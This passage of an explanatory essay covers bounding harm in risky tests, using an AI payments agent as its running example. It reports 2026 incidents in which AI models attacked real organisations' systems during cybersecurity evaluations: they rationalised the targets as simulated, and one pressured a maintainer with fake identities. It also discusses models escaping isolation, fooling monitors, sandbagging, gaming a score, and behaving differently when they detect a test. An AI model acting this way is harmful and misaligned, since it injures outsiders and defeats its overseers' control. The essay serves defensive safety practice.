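where the error allowance grows in proportion to the simulator's errors and is zero if the simulator is right. Suppose the budget is $1,000 and the owner tests 50 vending machines. An error allowance of $20 a machine would double the possible expected loss to $2,000. The owner doesn't know the true allowance beforehand, and the simulator is least reliable about actions that nobody has tried recently, which are the ones the test is for.

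A tight budget can also prevent a test from finding anything. Suppose demand may have changed only for large orders, which the current policy never places. If nothing has changed, each large order loses at least $50 more than the usual one. A budget of $10 at each of three reviews then pays for at most 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6 large orders on average. Parikh and colleagues prove that the chance of detecting a real change can exceed the chance of a false alarm by at most 0.6. If the owner accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of detection is at most 65 percent, however the data are analyzed.

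#### The vending-machine simulations

Parikh and colleagues simulated 999 vending machines in nine zones for 1,024 days. Each day, a strategy chose one of six order sizes for each machine while demand shifted at various speeds. The next table covers cases where ordering too much is expensive. The first two result columns show the change in value compared with keeping the old policy. The last column comes from a smaller fleet of 27 machines.

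| Strategy | Demand rises widely, unseen in the records | Demand has not changed | Chance of bankruptcy when few machines change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old policy | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| Update the simulator from ordinary sales | +51% | +0.7% | 7% |
| Run tests within a budget | +72% | −1.1% | 12% |
| Explore freely, favouring options that might be good (UCB) | +35% | −26% | 86% |
| Explore freely, using random guesses (Thompson sampling) | +50% | −95% | 41% |

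Tests within a budget did best when demand rose at many machines. When nothing had changed, they lost about 2 percent of the old policy's value in most cases compared with updating the simulator alone, slightly more than the 1.4 to 1.8 percent the simulator had predicted. Exploration without a budget could be ruinous. Bankruptcy was still possible with one, because the budget limits the cost of tests but not the cost of a change in demand.

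Testing was not always worthwhile. When demand rose at only a few machines, updating the simulator from ordinary sales usually gained 12 to 18 percent, more than testing did. When a wrong order cost little, no strategy gained more than 4 percent. Tests also lost most of their advantage when demand reversed every 256 days, because their results soon went out of date.

Choosing tests at random worked about as well as choosing those the simulator ranked highest. The simulator was useful mainly for deciding whether to test and estimating what a test would cost. These results come from one simulated business, so the percentages may not carry over to others. Still, the difference between capped tests and free exploration is large.

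### Bounding the probability of harm

Another approach is to check each proposed action and block it if the risk is too high. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use a committee of experts to explain why this is difficult. Each expert has a different theory of the world, and one theory is right, but nobody knows which. If the experts vote on whether an action is dangerous, the one who is right may be outvoted. Following the most pessimistic expert would be safe, but the committee can ignore pessimistic theories that fit the evidence badly enough.

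The method gives each theory a starting probability (its prior) and updates it to a posterior as data arrive. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any of the theories it keeps.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the bound. In this invented example, each of the four theories started with a prior of 25 percent.

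| Theory | Posterior | Probability that the action does harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 2% |
| C | 9% | 20% |
| D | 1% | 90% |

The average risk, weighted by the posteriors, is 3.4 percent. For a guarantee that holds with 95 percent probability, α must be just under 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. The program drops theory D, whose posterior is below 1.25 percent, and the bound is 20 percent. For a 99 percent guarantee, α must be just under 0.0025, so the program keeps theory D and the bound rises to 90 percent. A more reliable guarantee therefore blocks more actions, many of which may be harmless.

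These bounds are probabilistic because an unlucky run of observations can make the true theory look so unlikely that the program drops it. The proof limits the chance of this with the same fair-game argument that limited false alarms in the payments test. The chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

The bound limits only the probability of harm, not the amount. The guarantee also fails if the list of candidate theories doesn't include the true one.

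The records of harm must also be reliable. A theory that predicts harm and one that predicts *recorded* harm fit the data equally well while the recording works. Bengio and colleagues suggest treating interference with the records as itself a harm, so that the program tries to avoid the first instance.

They tried the method on a simulated bandit with ten options that "explodes" and ends the run if a reward is too high. Over 10,000 runs of up to 25 steps, a very low α prevented most explosions by blocking almost every action, so the program collected little reward. A high α allowed frequent explosions. Values in between performed much like using the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. In this test, the proven guarantee added little at settings that left the program useful.

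The calculation is also hard to do for realistic theories. A neural network could approximate it, but the network would make mistakes, and an AI agent might learn to propose actions that exploit them.

### Language-model agents

Language model agents can learn safety rules from very little feedback. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on small grid puzzles with hidden dangers. The agents received one-bit danger warnings, reflected on their experience, and wrote their own rules in ordinary language.

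In a puzzle about behaving well without a supervisor, both models reached a safety score of 41, while versions that did not reflect stayed at 17. In another puzzle, both found a safe detour and triggered no warnings. The danger signal also mattered. On one puzzle, a version that reflected only on its reward behaved safely at first, then learned to exploit the scoring system.

The results show that the agents had learned well by the end, but a good final score does not limit the harm an agent does while learning. A warning that comes after a dangerous action is acceptable in a grid puzzle, but in the payments test the money could already be gone.

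The firm can benefit from these methods without relying on their guarantees. An algorithm could choose which payments to release without approval, while the bank blocks payments beyond the $100,000 balance. The balance caps the money lost even if the algorithm's assumptions fail, and the test will probably lose much less if they hold.

| Method | Assumption | Kind of bound | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
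| Conservative bandits | A baseline with steady income | Probabilistic, on expected reward; hard if the baseline is fixed and known and rewards can't be negative | Trials that damage the baseline; a permitted loss that grows with time |
| Constrained Markov decision processes | A measurable cost | Average, often only after training | Rare, large losses; harm during training |
| SafeOpt | A safe starting point and smooth performance | Probabilistic, for each setting tried | Sudden jumps; changed conditions |
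| Quantilizers | A trusted policy with low, non-negative costs | Average, at most 1/q times the trusted policy's | Repeated choices; harm hidden in the trusted policy |
| Conformal policy control | Relevant data from a safe policy and a limited loss | A level of risk that the user sets | New conditions that the data do not cover |
| Budget in a simulator | An accurate simulator | Average, plus an allowance for error | Large errors about untried actions |
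| Bayesian bound on harm | The true theory is on the list | Probabilistic, on the chance of harm | A missing theory; false records; errors in the calculation |

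## Checking that the limits hold in practice

The account balance caps the loss in the payments test only if the bank refuses payments that the account can't cover. The bank may have agreed to this in the contract, but somebody may have entered the wrong setting, and the firm wouldn't find out until the agent overspent. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that a limit it had relied on in its safety tests had been missing for months.

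The tests were cybersecurity evaluations, which developers run before releasing an AI model to measure how well it can break into computers. Released models come with safeguards, including programs called classifiers that detect and block hacking attempts. Evaluators usually switch these safeguards off to see what the model itself can do. They give the model a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which it has to find a piece of information hidden on a simulated network. Switching off the safeguards lifts the safety restriction, and sealing the network off from the outside world is supposed to cap the harm.

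### A network that was not sealed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test, and two days later Anthropic began checking its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Across six of those runs, Claude gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations.

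Anthropic had relied on a simulated network built by an outside firm, Irregular. Because the two companies had misunderstood each other, the network had a working internet connection. Anthropic's prompt stated that Claude had no internet access and set no limits on where it could search.

The earliest of these runs took place in April, about three months before anyone noticed. Once Anthropic looked, it found all three incidents by the next day. The two victims it could reach hadn't detected anything either. In one incident, a company lost passwords and had a database with several hundred rows of real data exposed. In another, harmful software the model had published ran on 15 outside systems, and the model entered a security company's infrastructure. In the third, the model broke into an application at a company unconnected with the exercise.

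The review also missed a case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation, the company found more runs with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had taken control of an outsider's machine, changed its settings and viewed one person's private information, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

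Before July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the runs had ended. Sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. Failures occurred in six of 141,006 runs, and a random 10 percent sample would have had a 53 percent chance (0.9⁶) of missing all six.

Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

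#### How Anthropic corrected its explanation

In July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. The company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. In September, Anthropic withdrew the claim about Claude's beliefs, which it had based on Claude's written reasoning. It now attributed the behavior to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning about whether the systems were real, and a reckless willingness to do harm to finish the task.

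In one experiment, Anthropic took the evidence Claude Mythos 5 had seen during its incident and showed each piece separately to other copies of the model. They judged 79 percent of the pieces to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly recognized only about 1 percent as real during the incident. Strengthening the evidence changed the model's statements more than its actions. It abandoned its original plan only when Anthropic added an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet.

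In July, Anthropic had also found it somewhat reassuring that the newest of the three models stopped after identifying its target as real. But when the company restarted that model from earlier points in the transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so the first result may have been luck.

A sealed network would have prevented all four incidents whatever the models believed. The correction rules out counting a model's good judgment as a second limit. After its own incident, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) also concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

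### Internet access given on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers and allowed internet access so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would. It relied on the models to stay within the task but hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. No model breached or tried to breach the barrier around AISI's own systems, but that barrier did nothing to protect the public.

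Between 25 and 28 July, models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, a model tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no real-world harm from the 19 actions, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

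On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. But the behavior had begun up to three days earlier. Most of the delay was in detecting it, because AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

AISI accepted the risk of open internet access when models were less capable, and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as they improved. A limit that worked for one model may not work for its successor, so a new model should count as a new test.

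### Other cases and outside investigations

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls isolating them during evaluations and broke into Hugging Face in July. It also reports that the company's reasoning monitors did not cover those evaluations and that staff had failed to act on warning signs in May.

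Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had wrongly lumped these incidents together. OpenAI's models found a way out, Anthropic's were accidentally connected to the internet, and AISI's had permission to use it. Martin said that in all three cases nobody was monitoring the models. This slightly overstates the problem at AISI, where general monitoring did raise the alarm, but none of the three had a live monitor that could stop the models in time.

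METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has examined some of these failures. Two of its staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that coordinated with one another over several days. Anthropic has agreed to give METR at least eight weeks for a separate investigation. Under that agreement, METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information.

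METR (2026) also did an initial scan of its own evaluations and reported on 31 August that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic's first search missed a case.

### The test at Chernobyl

Operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine were running a safety test when reactor 4 exploded on 26 April 1986. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported on the accident that year and substantially revised its account in 1992.

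The 1986 Chernobyl test was meant to find out whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. The plan called for the reactor to run at 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat, less than a third of full power. On the afternoon of 25 April, staff disconnected the emergency cooling system, as planned. The electricity grid's controller then asked them to postpone the test, and the system stayed disconnected for the remaining 11 hours before the accident. INSAG concluded that this did not cause the accident, but saw it as a sign of a poor attitude to safety.

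Shortly after midnight, the power fell to about 30 megawatts. The operators withdrew control rods to raise it, but it reached only 200 megawatts, far below the planned minimum. With so few rods left in the core, the reactor was unstable. They went ahead with the test anyway. They had also blocked a signal that would have shut the reactor down automatically when the turbines stopped.

The Chernobyl operators started the test at 1:23 a.m. and pressed the emergency shutdown button 36 seconds later. The button inserted the control rods, but the rods' graphite sections initially increased the reaction at the bottom of the core. Within seconds the power surged and explosions destroyed the reactor. INSAG judged in 1992 that the shutdown may have been the decisive factor. Two workers died that night or soon after, and 28 more died of radiation sickness within months.

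The planners of Castle Bravo didn't know about the reaction that made their bomb so powerful, but Soviet engineers had already observed the effect of the rods in 1983, at a reactor of the same type in Lithuania. The designers had promised changes but had not yet made them.

INSAG's first report, which relied on information from Soviet experts, mostly blamed the operators. It stated, for example, that the rules forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts, but the 1992 report found that no such rule had existed. Falling below the planned minimum power therefore did not automatically end the test, so the minimum gave little protection.

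### Why layers can fail together

Adding a layer after one fails helps little if the new layer can fail for the same reason, as with the single password that could change both of the firm's payment limits. Anthropic's statement that Claude had no internet access might have looked like a second layer behind the sealed network, but it was true only if the network was sealed, so one mistake defeated both. The false statement may even have made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

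A small shared cause can cancel most of the benefit of extra layers. Suppose each layer fails in one run in 100, and a tenth of those failures come from a single cause that disables every layer at once. The shared cause then occurs in one run in 1,000. With n layers, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

0.001 + 0.009ⁿ,

where 0.009 is the chance that a layer fails for a reason of its own.

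| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Layers beyond the second add almost no protection. With two layers, halving the probability of the shared cause would reduce the chance that both fail from 1 in 925 to about 1 in 1,700, which no number of extra layers could achieve.

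A shared supplier can cause safety limits to fail at several companies. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in evaluations built by Irregular. Irregular traced its customers' public disclosures to one underlying problem in one evaluation scenario, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes the pattern as "three breaches, three labs, one vendor". A company that uses the same test environment as its competitors therefore can't treat their clean records as independent evidence that the environment is sealed.

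A monitor can also share a weakness with the model it watches. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor, like the model, accepted the argument that the model's surroundings were simulated. The company's new live monitors caught the behavior reliably.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated, and often attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results for models from other companies and warned that such justifications could make monitoring harder. A rule that blocks every connection to an outside address avoids this problem because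 it applies whatever the model's reasons are.

The firm in the payments test would create the same weakness if it used one copy of an AI model to prepare payments and another to check them. A forged invoice that fooled the first copy would probably fool the second. The bank's limit is a better second layer because it stops the payments when the money runs out, however convincing the invoices are.

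### A checklist for enforcing the limits

Each check in the table would have addressed at least one of these failures.

| Check | What went wrong without it | In the payments test |
|---|---|---|
| Verify isolation before every run | Anthropic's test network was open to the internet for months | Try to break each limit and confirm that the bank refuses |
| State the scope as instructions | Anthropic described the network wrongly and set no limits on the search | Tell the agent to pay only listed suppliers |
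| Monitor live | AISI's models acted for up to three days before anyone noticed | Have the auditor watch payments as they go out |
| Stop on departure from the plan | Chernobyl's operators continued at 200 megawatts | Pause if the agent's software or the supplier list changes |
| Rehearse the return to the fallback | Chernobyl's emergency shutdown increased the power | Restore human approval in a drill and time it |

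#### Verify isolation before every run

The most direct way to check a limit is to try to break it. Before the payments test, an employee could attempt one payment of $501, one to an unlisted account and one larger than the balance. If the bank accepts any of them, the firm has found a fault at little cost, provided the money goes to another account it owns. A record of past payments within the limits would not reveal the fault.

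Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. They should also have the model search the environment for weaknesses beforehand, under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sealed environment.

One check at the start isn't enough, because people keep changing the system. If each change has a 2 percent chance of opening a gap, 20 changes have a 33 percent chance of opening at least one. The firm should also record the date and settings of each check, so that if it later discovers a fault, it can tell which payments the fault could have affected.

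Configuration errors can persist despite a determined effort to remove them. AISI paused its riskiest evaluations after the July incident and had resumed most of its work by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In December it published a new test in which two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a configuration error had given the models a better starting position than AISI intended. This error was in the simulated network, and the article mentions no harm to outsiders.

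#### State the scope as instructions

Anthropic now recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if somebody leaves a connection open, which would make the claim of no access false.

Instructions help, but their effect can fade quickly. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder came right before the model's next step, the model stopped 90 percent of the time. It stopped 55 percent of the time with one step in between, and 40 percent with three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The original runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, so an instruction given once at the start might have had little effect by the end. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026,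 also warns against relying on prompts alone.

The task must also be possible within the scope. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt led the model to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. AISI thinks this encouraged some of the violations, but not all, because models also broke the limits in runs where they had the information they needed. Anthropic now asks evaluators to confirm that each exercise has a solution. In the payments test, the agent needs a way to hand back an invoice that it can't pay within the rules.

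#### Monitor live

After the incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to leave a test environment. It blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI introduced live monitoring and tighter network controls, and no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

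An alert is useful only if somebody has to act on it, as Knight Capital's 97 unread emails showed. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a sensible default because staff must pause the activity if they are still unsure. But at the pace of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in, 30 minutes would allow about 180 more actions. Where a wrong action could do serious harm, the system should block it before people investigate.

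#### Stop on departure from the plan

Leaving the range of conditions that people have analyzed is reason enough to stop a test, because the limit on the loss may no longer hold. A stopping rule based only on harm would not have stopped the Chernobyl test before it began, because nothing had visibly gone wrong at 200 megawatts, even though the plan's weak safety case applied only to a reactor running at 700 megawatts or more.

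The people running a test should therefore write down the conditions it depends on. For the payments test, these include the version of the agent's software, the list of suppliers, the bank's settings and the presence of an auditor. If any of them changes, payments should stop until someone has checked that the $100,000 cap still holds.

Someone who isn't waiting for the result should decide whether to resume the test. Chernobyl's staff had tried similar tests in earlier years without success, and if they had cancelled this one, they might have had to wait until the next planned shutdown to try again. People in that position are likely to see a departure from the plan as an obstacle to work around.

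#### Rehearse the return to the fallback

A shutdown has to work from any state the test might reach. Chernobyl's control rods could shut the reactor down safely from many positions, but not from the one the operators had put them in. A drill under ordinary conditions would have given the operators false confidence. When a realistic drill is too dangerous, as in a reactor, engineers have to rely on calculations and simulations, and the test should avoid any state where these predict the shutdown could fail.

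The model being tested may also need a way to stop. In Anthropic's January incident, Claude had accidentally made its exercise impossible. It tried eight times to end the task, failed, and then looked for other ways to complete it. A working exit might have prevented the attack.

*Securing AI testing environments* recommends that organizations test their emergency shutdown procedures and give agents short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly. The firm can do both before its agent makes a real payment. It could queue 20 small payments between its own accounts, order a stop halfway through, and see how many still go out. It should then check that the agent's login no longer works, that no scheduled payments remain, and that the approvers can handle the work that comes back to them.

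Suppose this drill shows that restoring approval takes half a day. The agent could make ten more payments in that time, worth up to $5,000. The firm could avoid most of that loss by first having the bank freeze the account, which might take a minute, and then restoring approval.

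## Interpreting the result and deciding what follows

Suppose the payments test is over, the follow-up period has passed, and all 200 payments reached the right supplier. The agent could still be unsafe. An agent that misdirects 1 percent of payments would have a 13 percent chance (0.99^200) of making no mistakes in 200 payments.

### What a clean result rules out

If each payment independently fails with probability p, the chance that n payments all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that would give a clean result only 5 percent of the time:

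(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

After 200 clean payments, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/200, or 1.5 percent. At the firm's full volume of 10,000 payments a month, that would be 150 bad payments a month. If each lost $500, the firm would lose $900,000 a year to save $300,000 in staff time. Dropping approval saves money only if the failure rate is below 0.5 percent, and the firm would need 600 clean payments to rule out a higher rate.

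A tighter cap on losses makes a test more likely to miss rare harms. If the firm can tolerate a total loss of B and each payment can lose at most c, it can release B/c payments at once. If none of them fail, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3c/B. Halving B doubles that upper limit.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean payments needed | Tolerance needed if all go out at once |
|---|---|---|
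| 1.5% | 200 | $100,000 |
| 0.5% | 600 | $300,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | $1.5 million |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | $15 million |

Releasing the payments in stages lets the firm reuse a small tolerance, but at 20 payments a day, 30,000 payments would take about six years.

*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital that is short of heart monitors and puts low-risk patients with a suspected heart attack in ordinary beds. After six months and 100 patients, none has had a cardiac arrest. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

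The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the firm detects only half of its bad payments, the limit for 200 payments doubles to 3 percent. The rule also assumes that the payments are independent trials. If the agent's mistakes depend on the layout of a supplier's invoices, and the 200 payments went to 20 suppliers, the test is closer to 20 trials than 200, and the limit is about 14 percent.

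### An upper limit is not a best estimate

Planning for 150 bad payments a month would be too pessimistic, because 1.5 percent is the highest plausible rate, not the expected one. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, recommend combining the result with earlier knowledge. Suppose the firm treats its approvers' past refusals as equivalent to having seen 100 payments, one of them bad. Adding the 200 good payments from the test gives a rate of one in 300, or about 33 bad payments a month. At $500 each, these would cost $200,000 a year, which is less than the approvers cost.

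Planning for the worst plausible rate can even be the less cautious choice. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negative results and no false alarms. The rule of three gave a high estimate of the false-alarm rate, which made her positive result look less serious. With that estimate, the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8 percent, compared with 5.3 percent using the average of the plausible rates.

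Winkler and colleagues' advice is harder to follow when a restriction has prevented evidence from being collected. The firm knows which payments its approvers refused, but not how many would have lost money. If its decision depends on how much weight it gives its record of refusals, it needs results from more payments before it decides.

### Two trials that lifted COVID-19 restrictions

Norway closed all its gyms in March 2020. *Covid-19 transmission in fitness centers in Norway* (Helsingen, Løberg and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial that reopened five of them in Oslo to a random half of its volunteers for about three weeks. The volunteers were aged 18 to 64 and had no condition that put them at high risk from the virus. Staff enforced distances of one or two metres and made people clean the equipment.

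*Same-day SARS-CoV-2 antigen test screening* (Revollo, Blanco and colleagues, 2021) describes an indoor concert that the researchers held in Barcelona on 12 December 2020. Everyone who enrolled took a rapid test that day, and the researchers sent a random half of those who tested negative into the concert and the rest home. The audience wore N95 masks in a well-ventilated hall but could sing, dance and stand close together.

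| | Oslo gyms | Barcelona concert |
|---|---|---|
| People randomly given access | 1,896 | 523 |
| People randomly refused access | 1,868 | 524 |
| Infections found with access | 1 of 1,682 tested | 0 of 465 analysed |
| Infections found without access | 0 of 1,334 tested | 2 of 495 analysed |
| Estimated difference, in percentage points | +0.05 | −0.15 |
| 95% interval for the difference | −0.05 to 0.16 | −0.72 to 0.44 |

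Helsingen and colleagues had decided beforehand that a difference of less than one percentage point would not count as a meaningful increase, and the observed difference was well below that. The one infected person had not trained at the gym until the day of the test, and two people at their workplace had recently tested positive, so the gym was probably not the source.

But the researchers had chosen the margin expecting about 1 percent of each group to test positive, and only one of 3,016 people did. Oslo recorded 105 new cases among 690,000 people in the first two weeks of the trial, and at that rate a group of 1,896 would have about 0.3 cases. Many infections go unrecorded, but quite possibly nobody infectious trained in the five gyms.

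To learn whether gyms spread the virus, researchers need to count visits by infectious people, because visits by healthy people don't show whether it spreads. If one infectious person came and infected nobody, the chance of spread on such a visit could still be as high as 95 percent, since even at that rate 5 percent of such visits would infect nobody.

Valberg, Gran and colleagues (2022), in a letter to the journal, argue that randomization has no real value when so few people are infectious, and that the result cannot be applied to places with more infection. They also object that participants' results depend on one another, because infection passes between people, and that the trial largely ignored this. Helsingen and colleagues accept that the low number of infections limited the trial. They restrict their conclusion to gyms that take the same precautions while infection is rare, and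 that restricted conclusion is reasonable.

Antibody tests a month after the trial began gave the opposite result, with 0.8 percent of those tested in the gym group positive, against 2.4 percent of the others. Nobody had tested the participants for antibodies at the start. Helsingen and colleagues think chance differences at the start are unlikely to explain the gap, and suggest that people shut out of the gyms may have exercised in less controlled places.

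Infection was more common in Barcelona, but everyone who entered the hall had been screened that day. Revollo and colleagues later ran more sensitive tests on the entrance swabs and found traces of the virus in 28 of the 960 people they analysed. They could not grow live virus from any of these samples, so probably nobody in the audience was infectious. The trial therefore supports same-day screening, but it does not show whether the masks and ventilation would have protected the crowd from an infectious person.

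The researchers had planned for 1,000 people in each group, but the health authorities made them halve that number. This limited both the possible harm and the evidence. With no infections among 465 people, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.65 percent for the infection rate. The limit would have been 0.3 percent with no infections among 1,000 people.

### Harms that appear only at scale

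In July 2021, two outdoor festivals in Catalonia also used masks and same-day tests, but they admitted tens of thousands of people. *Association between two mass-gathering outdoor events and incidence of SARS-CoV-2 infections* (Suñer, Coma and colleagues, 2022) compared visitors with people matched for sex, approximate age, area, vaccination status and infection history. Three to ten days later, 4.1 percent of the first festival's visitors had tested positive, against 1.7 percent of the matched group. At the second, the figures were 2.4 and 1.1 percent. These differences amount to about 800 extra cases among visitors to the two festivals.

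More than size had changed since the concert. The more contagious delta variant was now dominant, and weekly infections in Catalonia were about six times as high. Festival-goers may also have been more sociable than the people matched with them. The comparison can't separate these causes, but it shows that the clean result in December was little guarantee of another in July. When the concert trial was published, an expert comment published by the Science Media Centre (2021) warned against generalising from such studies because the conditions behind them can change.

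Some harms grow faster than the number of cases. Suppose the agent sometimes confuses two similar invoices and pays one of them twice. There are 19,900 possible pairs among 200 invoices and about 50 million among 10,000, so 50 times as many invoices create about 2,500 times as many chances of confusion. If a test on 200 invoices had a 1 percent chance of producing one double payment, a full month of 10,000 would produce about 25. Before widening the real test, the firm can look for this problem in a simulation with 10,000 old invoices, where no money moves.

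Other effects depend on people finding out that the restriction has been lifted. Thieves who haven't heard of a 10-day test have little reason to study the company during it, but they may well do so if the company stops checking its payments permanently.

### Subjects picked for low risk

People who design a capped test usually start with the cases least likely to go wrong. This protects the subjects, but a clean result then applies only to cases like theirs. The gym trial excluded people over 65 and those with diabetes or heart disease, who would have suffered most from an infection. The concert required N95 masks and maximum ventilation. *COVID-19 risk mitigation in reopening mass cultural events*, a study of events in Liverpool, points out that these conditions do not reflect how events can normally run.

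The payments test covers invoices of up to $500 from existing domestic suppliers. Suppose these make up 80 percent of the firm's payments, and the agent handles them perfectly but misdirects one in ten of the rest. The test would show no errors, but full release would result in 200 misdirected payments a month.

The firm can lift the approval requirement only for the kinds of payment it has tested, or it can add harder kinds to the test and judge each kind separately, which takes more data. If it divides 200 payments equally among four kinds and finds no failures in one of them, the failure rate for that kind could still be as high as about 6 percent.

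### Systems that behave differently under test

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Repeating that test would not have shown regulators what the cars did on the road. An AI system might also behave differently when it detects a test, even if nobody programmed it to.

Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, study when this would pay. ("Sandbagging" means hiding an ability by underperforming.) In their model, an AI agent does T tasks under evaluation and gets a danger score for each. The agent is misaligned, so the danger score is also its reward. If its running total reaches a threshold, the evaluators shut it down or retrain it. If it stays below, it acts without supervision for another T′ steps. Its expected reward is

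reward during the evaluation + chance of passing × T′ × average reward of its most dangerous action.

In one simulation, the evaluation had 50 tasks, the failure threshold was a total score of 200, and the most dangerous action scored 78.4 on average. An agent that always took this action would fail after about three tasks. An agent that passed could expect to score 78,400 by taking it for 1,000 unsupervised steps, so the best strategy was to choose mostly the safest action until the evaluation ended.

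Dyer and colleagues then tried to tell such an agent from one that is incapable of anything dangerous. Their statistical test compares how well each explanation fits the sequence of scores. It separated the two almost perfectly with a lenient threshold of 500, however long the unsupervised period was. With a strict threshold of 100, it was nearly useless once that period reached 100 steps, because a strict evaluation forces the dangerous agent to act almost like the harmless one. They suggest keeping the agent from knowing how strict the evaluation is or how much freedom it may get afterwards. The method needs a good model of both kinds of agent, and they acknowledge that an agent aware of the method might hide in subtler ways.

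A bounded-damage experiment has the same weakness. An agent that behaved as if it wanted to steal could take at most $100,000 during the payments test, but far more after the firm permanently removed the approval requirement. This gives the agent a reason to wait until the test is over, and a lower cap strengthens that reason.

#### When the agent cannot tell

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to show that what we can learn from a test depends heavily on whether the agent can recognise it as a test. An agent that always can, and cares only about what happens afterwards, will behave well in any number of tests, so its test record does not help predict how it will behave later.

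If the agent can never tell the test from real use, it has to misbehave at the same rate in both. In the simplest case, the agent values passing only because it can misbehave afterwards. With n tests, its best choice is then to misbehave about once in n cases. For the 200 payments, that gives it a 37 percent chance of passing, followed by about 50 bad payments a month at full volume. The test would catch most such agents and limit how often the others misbehave.

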